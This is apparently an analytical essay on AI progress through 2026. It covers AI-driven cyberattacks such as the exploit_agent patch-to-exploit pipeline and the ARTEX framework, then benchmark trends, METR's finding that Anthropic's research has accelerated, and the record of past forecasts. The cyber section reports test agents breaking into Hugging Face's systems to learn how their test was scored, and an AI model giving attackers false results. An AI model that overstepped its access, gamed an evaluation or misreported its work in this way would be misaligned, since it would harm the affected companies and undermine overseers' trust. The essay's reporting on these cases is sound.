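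Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the general picture, including the AI's errors. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig investigated. The attacker found access keys that the victim had left in public storage, and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud account in under ten minutes. Sysdig inferred that the attacker used a language model, partly because the attacker tried account numbers that didn't exist, some of them just digits in ascending or descending order. Those mistakes hardly slowed the attack because a program can try something else within seconds, though an invented password matters more when a person has to spend time checking it.

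### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's threat researchers documented a much larger campaign by a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic in and out of a network, in 55 countries. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check on identity, rather than through a flaw in the firewalls.

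The attacker ran the operation, using commercial AI tools to plan the attacks, write the software and generate commands. One tool was used for most of the operation and a second for help moving around inside a network. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of user passwords and targeted the backups, which Amazon took as likely preparation for ransomware. Amazon had unusually direct evidence because the attacker left AI-written plans, victims' settings and source code on a publicly accessible server.

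The attacker usually gave up on well-defended networks and found easier ones. AI had let an unskilled person reach more targets but had not supplied the skill to defeat good defences. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, also found that an attacker's own skill largely determines how much AI helps. Unskilled people could assemble working malicious tools but lacked the expertise to develop them further.

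By the second quarter of 2026, agents were doing longer stretches of work unaided. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign from them. The campaign took less than six hours and captured thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations and people. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without manual help. But when Google published the case in September, it said it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

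### exploit_agent

Two months later, Google reported that it had. Its researchers had found an exposed server holding a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. It exploits the time between the release of a software update, or patch, and its installation. As Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes it, the framework works as follows:

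1. It takes the code of a popular web application from before and after a patch.
2. It compares the two versions and looks for the flaw that the developers repaired.
3. It writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit, without asking anyone for approval.

Suppose a patch adds a line that checks whether a visitor is allowed to open a requested file. The new line suggests that the old version let anyone open private files, and every website that has not installed the patch still has that flaw. Skilled attackers have long compared versions by hand to find such flaws. If software does this, an attacker can examine many more patches, and website owners have less time to install them.

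The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden programs that give an attacker remote control of a website. Comments in one file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, said this was the first case her team had found of an attacker automating how they found a flaw, wrote the exploit and broke in (Information Age, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*). In May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) had reported AI helping with the first two steps.

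The stolen data shows that the operator was more than a hobbyist, but it doesn't show that exploit_agent was used to steal it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly link the thefts to an exploit the framework had written, or say how many organisations were affected. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the find more cautiously than Google did, as a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". His description fits the published evidence better, because Google has not published a record of a complete attack. The November date also doesn't show when such systems first appeared, since Google found this one only because its operator carelessly left a server open.

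### The FBI notice on ARTEX

On 13 November 2026, three days before Google's report, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing framework that anyone could download. Its developer had published it in July for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were still circulating. ARTEX relies on outside language models. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek, which did not visibly resist when an attacker presented the work as a security test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

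The user states an objective in plain language, and ARTEX divides it into tasks for its agents. The FBI reported that some intrusions had gone from the choice of a target to privileged access, meaning control over protected parts of a system, in under three hours. The confirmed harm is smaller than the largest numbers in the coverage suggest. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gathers these figures:

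| Campaign | Reported targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise, October 2026 | more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments | at least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | more than 200 organisations in 14 countries | at least nine compromised |
| Three South Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | personal data of about 67,000 people |
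| A South Korean gang, seven of whom police arrested | more than 90 organisations | about 8.2 million records, mostly taken with ARTEX |

The FBI's statement on the ConnectWise attack, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication", although some news reports said that the attackers had gained access to all 2,250 customer environments. If the table's figures are right, about 7% of the attempts are known to have succeeded. The Vapor Panda row is less certain because The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes a different figure, about 140 targets breached in 11 days, to the same security company, CrowdStrike.

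Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems, which imitate vulnerable services, captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' own working records. In the largest campaign, the agents searched for keys to paid AI services, tested them and used the working ones to pay for more searching. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators told the agents which countries to target, in what order, and which kinds of site to prefer. Sample instructions also put mainland China and government websites off limits.

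The agents' records are better evidence of what people asked them to do than of what they achieved. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, Amazon could not verify the results the agents claimed on systems it didn't monitor. Claude had given its operators false results in the GTG-1002 campaign, and these agents may have done the same.

Theft of this kind also removes one of the few practical limits on attackers, the cost of good models and computing power, which Google had named as one of the main barriers for criminals. Help Net Security reports that in several cases in 2026, attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models at the victims' expense, with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total.

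### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents, with no criminal directing them, gained unauthorised access to parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how their test was scored. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI rejected the allegations.

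In one respect this intrusion was more autonomous than anything in Google's report, because no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. It is also better documented than most criminal cases, since OpenAI and outside investigators published what they found. It is evidence of what agents can do to a real company and of the risks of testing them. It does not show what criminals can do, because OpenAI's agents had the resources of a leading laboratory, whereas most ARTEX users relied on cheap models.

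### Whether autonomous cybercrime has arrived

In a short public announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google makes the claim in the title and then promotes its own security products. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was more measured in the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He said that attackers mostly still exploit known, unpatched flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

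In the cases above, attackers got in through weak passwords, exposed keys and uninstalled patches, and owners could have prevented many of the intrusions with ordinary precautions. These old methods are a good reason not to exaggerate the models' skill. But they are weak evidence about the models' autonomy, because a machine can try known techniques on a large number of targets by itself.

Attacks have run without human direction since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread from computer to computer. The WannaCry ransomware also spread by itself in 2017, exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before. Both could use only the methods their creators had written into them. If exploit_agent works as Google describes, it can turn a newly released patch into an attack that nobody wrote in advance. An agent can also read an error message and try another approach.

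The other common reply is that people still choose the targets. In the ARTEX campaigns that Amazon observed, people chose the countries and the kinds of site, and the agents found the particular systems. In another case from 2026, the AI had a larger part in the choice. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model for "target selection and decision-making" as well as for writing code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* notes that the same person also exploited flaws by hand.

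Autonomy is more usefully judged by whether anyone has to direct the steps between the aim and the intrusion than by whether software forms its own criminal aims, because a crime normally has a person who wants something from it. Only something like the Hugging Face intrusion would come close to software forming such aims, and that was not a criminal's work. By the first test, AI was doing most of the work in some serious crimes by the second half of 2025. exploit_agent is the best evidence for intrusions with nobody directing the steps, but it is a single system with no published victim count. The security company CloudSEK claims to have found another, a group of agents that ran whole intrusions unattended after an operator set their tasks by text message. CloudSEK based this on files from an exposed server and did not watch the agents work.

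Nobody has documented criminals using AI to carry out a stealthy, fully autonomous attack on a well-defended organisation. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google acknowledges that invented details and conspicuous traffic make today's attack frameworks less reliable, and it expects careful spies to use them selectively.

It is also hard to say how much AI has added to cybercrime overall. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before a fix existed, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and the count does not show which attackers used AI. Hundreds of exploits that appeared after a patch in October did not work and were probably written by AI, according to the same report.

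### Counting the years

How long AI took to go from barely coherent text to largely carrying out cybercrime depends on which events mark the start and end. The dates below are publication or disclosure dates. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about two months before announcing it, so the later dates could shift by a few months.

| Starting point | To the extortion campaign, August 2025 | To exploit_agent, November 2026 |
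|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's text generators, May 2015 | 10 years 3 months | 11 years 6 months |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 6 years 6 months | 7 years 9 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5 years 3 months | 6 years 6 months |

The gap comes close to "five years" only if it is measured from GPT-3 to the extortion campaign of August 2025. But GPT-3 was better than barely coherent, since readers could hardly tell its short news articles from human ones, and the campaign was not autonomous, since a criminal was directing it. GPT-2, which produced a reasonable sample about half the time, is a fairer example of barely coherent text. Crime in which AI did most of the steps came six and a half years after GPT-2, and the first reported system that ran without a person came nearly eight years after it. Text that fell apart within a sentence was typical of 2015, more than ten years before either.

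Five years before Google's report on exploit_agent, Codex could already solve more than a quarter of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

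## 2026: whether progress has sped up, and how it compares with real work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, is the broadest measure of whether the pace of AI progress is changing.

### How the index joins its benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, whose method the index uses, had a computer find the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best matched the known scores. Their 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but they could still compare models that had no test in common.

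Suppose every slope is 1 and an old model scores 50% on test A, so its ability equals A's difficulty. A middling model scores 88% on A and 50% on test B. By the formula, it is 2 points above A and level with B, so B is 2 points harder than A. A new model then scores 88% on B, which puts it 2 points above B and 4 points above the old model. The old and new models can be compared without taking the same test because the middling model took both.

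The published index uses a different scale from Ho and colleagues' paper. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 points apart in the paper and are about 24 apart on the index, so one point in the paper equals about 23 ECI points.

A combined score does not show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their combined scores implied. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than implied and Gemini models did better. Even so, the combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons for the same models, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

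### Faster since 2024

These are Epoch AI's scores for four models that led the field. The last column is the average gain per year since the row above.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent steady acceleration in the last column is less reliable than fits to all the leading models, because each figure depends on just two models and Epoch AI revises the scores slightly between editions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace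 therefore seems to have nearly doubled once, in 2024, and then held steady.

AI can hardly have caused that change. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. He suggests that laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Such scaling gives fast gains for a while and then becomes unaffordable. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks fits that description. If he is right, the pace since 2024 is faster partly because some gains came earlier than they otherwise would have, and later progress will be slower, though the index shows no sign of slowing so far.

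### How long the hard tests lasted

Within months, AI models were scoring well on several benchmarks that their designers had meant to last. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the coloured-grid puzzles on which o3 did well. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

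| Test | Early best score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3%, April 2025 | 77.1%, February 2026 | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra's score on the new set amounts to missing one problem. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are o3's, measured by ARC Prize, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, reported by Google at the model's launch.

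Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input during a long game. Because the model and the date were the same, the gap reflects the set-up rather than progress over time. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, such as Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July. The higher score is a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's software could get from the model.

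These short lifetimes show that progress was fast, but they are poor evidence that it was accelerating, since steady gains can also saturate a test quickly. When hard tests saturate, the index also becomes less certain for the most capable models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's own analysis, notes that most of the benchmarks were already too easy to place Claude Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower its score.

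### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outsiders can normally test only the models that companies release, and usually know little about how those models were developed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprising if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

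The central measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The unreleased models affect this estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, do not fit that pattern.

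METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. That share applies to the increase in pace, not to all of the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. On this simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the current 1.9, or 38% of progress.

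METR thought causes other than AI's contribution had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. That is consistent with Anthropic's earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, which attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers. On this account, AI's contribution grew during 2026. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, not by doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

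Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace. People in earlier studies had overestimated how much AI helped them. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspected this was because they remembered the earlier studies.

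### How far to trust the finding

Anthropic redacted the public version of a roughly 100-page report, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also turned down a few of METR's data requests. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would be commercially harmful and could help other companies speed up too.

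Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but accepts free access to AI companies' models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which would be an odd thing for a company to do if it wanted to exaggerate its progress. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence seems to have changed the minds of people who saw it, which gives the finding some support even though nobody else can check that evidence.

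METR also gave reasons it might be wrong. AECI mostly covers tasks that software or another model can grade, and progress may not have sped up as much on the tasks that Chan and Huamani call "messy" in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look high. METR might also have underestimated the speedup, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

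A low starting rate could explain why Anthropic's pace doubled while the industry's did not. In a note to his critique of METR's chart, Naam writes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. If a company's models gain 8 points a year while the best models anywhere gain 15, the company can double its pace by catching up with the leaders, without changing the rate for the field as a whole. Catching up cannot explain gains that put a company well ahead of its rivals, but the public index does not yet include the unreleased models needed to tell whether Anthropic has made such gains.

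In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a related illusion in AI companies' sales. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he could measure. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

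### Whether money explains the speed-up

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but they attribute much of the acceleration to growth in spending and other inputs, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They find that spending on research has grown so much that each further unit of progress costs more than the last.

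For example, if the pace of progress rises with the square root of research spending, a company that quadruples its spending doubles its pace, and each step forward costs twice as much as before. Someone who looked only at benchmark scores would see the pace double and might credit AI, even though the research had not become more efficient.

METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, because a company also spends money on experiments that never become products, on data, on staff and on running its own models for its researchers. Spending on all of these can grow faster while training runs stay on their old trend. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics at rival laboratories raised both the missing data and the rapid growth of spending on compute.

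The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic runs thousands of copies of Claude to help its researchers, an economist can correctly count the bill as extra spending, and METR can correctly count the results as AI's contribution. The important question is how much faster the research would have gone if the company had spent the same money on more people or more experiments. Garicano and Imas leave open how much of the gain came from AI, and METR calls its 80% figure a guess. For now, the safest conclusion is that Anthropic did speed up, though the speedup may be well above or below twofold, and that AI's share of it is unknown.

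A narrower doubt is whether the faster progress extends to most economically valuable work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) separates narrow AI capabilities from broad ones, because models might get better at benchmarks of AI research without improving at other economically valuable work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even large and accelerating gains in mathematics and coding might change the economy little in the near term if most jobs need other skills. Testing these doubts requires results on real work.

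### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its agents succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, broken down by task length. Google published a similar chart for its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. OpenAI updated its figures in November using a revised method.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, compares these figures with the benchmark trends in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the agents used. By his calculation, estimates based on benchmark scores would be 33 times as long for OpenAI (nearly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google. Todd had used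 AECI to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Part of the gap arises because a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, whereas METR bases its task lengths on newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do tasks on METR's own software. If the same ratio applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to between two- and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that this can make a difference of up to tenfold, and says that METR and the forecasters he criticises had warned of it.

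An agent with a short horizon for unaided work can also speed up a researcher's work substantially. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks, and that a researcher takes two minutes to check each result and redoes every failure from scratch. The average task then takes the researcher 2 + 0.2 × 16 minutes, or 5.2 minutes instead of 16. If such tasks fill half of the researcher's day and the other half doesn't change, the researcher gets about one and a half times as much done. This fits METR's finding that AI helped Anthropic mainly as an assistant. Agents can also complete longer tasks with some supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI needed a person to step in.

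Naam's evidence on growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the early forecasts implied. The difference between experts and newcomers does not explain this, because a constant ratio between their times would not affect the growth rate. A change in the tasks might explain it, since researchers who see a model improve tend to give it vaguer and more difficult requests, some of which will take no longer than the old ones. The success rate at a given length could then stay flat while the model gets better. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks are fixed, but that also means it leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. Five months of data, with a change of method partway through, are also too little to establish a trend.

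In September, Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that there was no sign yet of faster progress. He now accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but disputes the cause and the practical importance.

### Six thousand ordinary tasks

AI research is an unusual job, and employees of OpenAI and Google are unusual users of AI, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a far wider range of work. The MIT team started with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to find tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 specific examples covering 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models.

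People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would view them. A score of 7 meant the work was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

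Task length made surprisingly little difference. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. New models therefore improve by about the same amount on short and long tasks, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide. In a crashing wave, the alternative, models would go quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them.

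They report two measures of speed that seem to contradict each other. The length of task that models complete at a constant success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

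Both figures describe the same movement of the same curve. In the study's formula,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − 0.27 log₁₀ T,

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time for the task and a rises as models improve. The figures imply that a rose by about 0.36 a year. At a fixed length, that takes a model from 60% to 68% in a year, a steady but unspectacular gain. To find how much longer a task could become with the success rate still at 60%, one divides 0.36 by 0.27. The answer is 1.33 tenfold increases, or about 21 times as long. When the curve is nearly flat, a small upward shift moves any given success rate a very long way to the right.

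The same improvement would look quite different on a steeper curve, such as the one METR's figures gave for Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Worker ratings | Curve as steep as Opus 4.5's |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Success after one year, starting from 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Growth per year in task length at constant success | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Doubling time of task length | 2.7 months | 13.5 months |

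Doubling times from studies with different slopes are therefore not comparable measures of speed. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, combined with Opus 4.5's slope, implies that success on a task of fixed length would rise from 60% to about 82% in a year. Models were improving faster on METR's tasks than on the workers' tasks, even though task length took longer to double on METR's.

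The halving time of failures is the more reliable of the study's two figures, because the doubling time depends on participants' own estimates of task times. Random errors in those estimates make the curve of success against task length look flatter than it is, which shortens the apparent doubling time. The success rates also have weaknesses. The researchers chose tasks that suited language models, and a rater who reads a plausible document may miss a mistake that would show up in use. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so they cannot confirm or refute it. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the lowest standard, but regard this as an upper bound because it assumes that the recent pace continues.

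The importance of Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI also depends on this slope. If success there fell as gently with task length as it did in the worker ratings, a model that succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks would succeed on about 73% of tasks that take nearly nine hours. If success fell as steeply as it did for Opus 4.5, the model would succeed on only about a third of those longer tasks.

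## How earlier forecasts of the pace turned out

In 2016, AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would match people at a list of tasks. The median answers were about 2024 for writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, and about 2026 for writing a school history essay that would earn high marks. Codex was writing short Python functions in 2021, and in March 2023 GPT-4 earned the top grade on the American advanced high-school exam in US history, which includes essays. Both forecasts were therefore about three years too late. The researchers were off by much more on mathematics, expecting AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, around 2050. In 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam exam.

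The same researchers were too optimistic about robots. They expected one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none could by then. Their longer-range answers depended heavily on wording. They gave a median of 45 years when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. Such answers were also unstable. In later surveys in the same series, the median date for the first of these milestones moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

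Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better than them within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only reading images. Software did read images well in many studies, but radiologists also decide which scans patients need and discuss the findings with other doctors. A hospital that wants to do without radiologists also has to satisfy regulators and insurers.

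### Prize money on benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create MATH and MMLU, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting* (2022) describes the contest, which ran on the platform Hypermind. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the scoring rule rewarded forecasters for giving their honest probabilities.

The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%.

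Both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' stated range, so the forecasts were wrong about more than the central estimate. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast for 2026 with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached 50.3% four years before that.

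Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the MATH forecast for 2022 would have looked much more accurate, but the forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been too low.

The contest's other two questions attract less attention. Progress was somewhat faster than the forecasters expected on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on recognising images subtly altered to fool the software.

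Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the following year and described them in a follow-up, also called *AI Forecasting* (2023). The results fell close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Benchmarks seem much easier to forecast once models have begun to make progress on them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political and economic questions, gave 2.3%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached a gold-medal score. One unlikely result proves little. But across four questions, including ones on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results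 an average chance of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%, so the superforecasters' skill in other fields evidently did not make up for knowing less about AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares events in 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024. Most had found the survey through social media or the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so one might have expected respondents to overestimate progress.

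The respondents' median forecasts of benchmark scores were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model reached 40.7%. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, they expected a score of 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Their forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish alarming hacking scores.

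The survey's forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. They forecast 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and it did raise it. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

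Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. Accuracy in predicting scores a year ahead therefore doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the group considered 2027 the most likely year, but that the median estimate of its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was already 2028. A slower outcome would therefore count only partly against the forecast.

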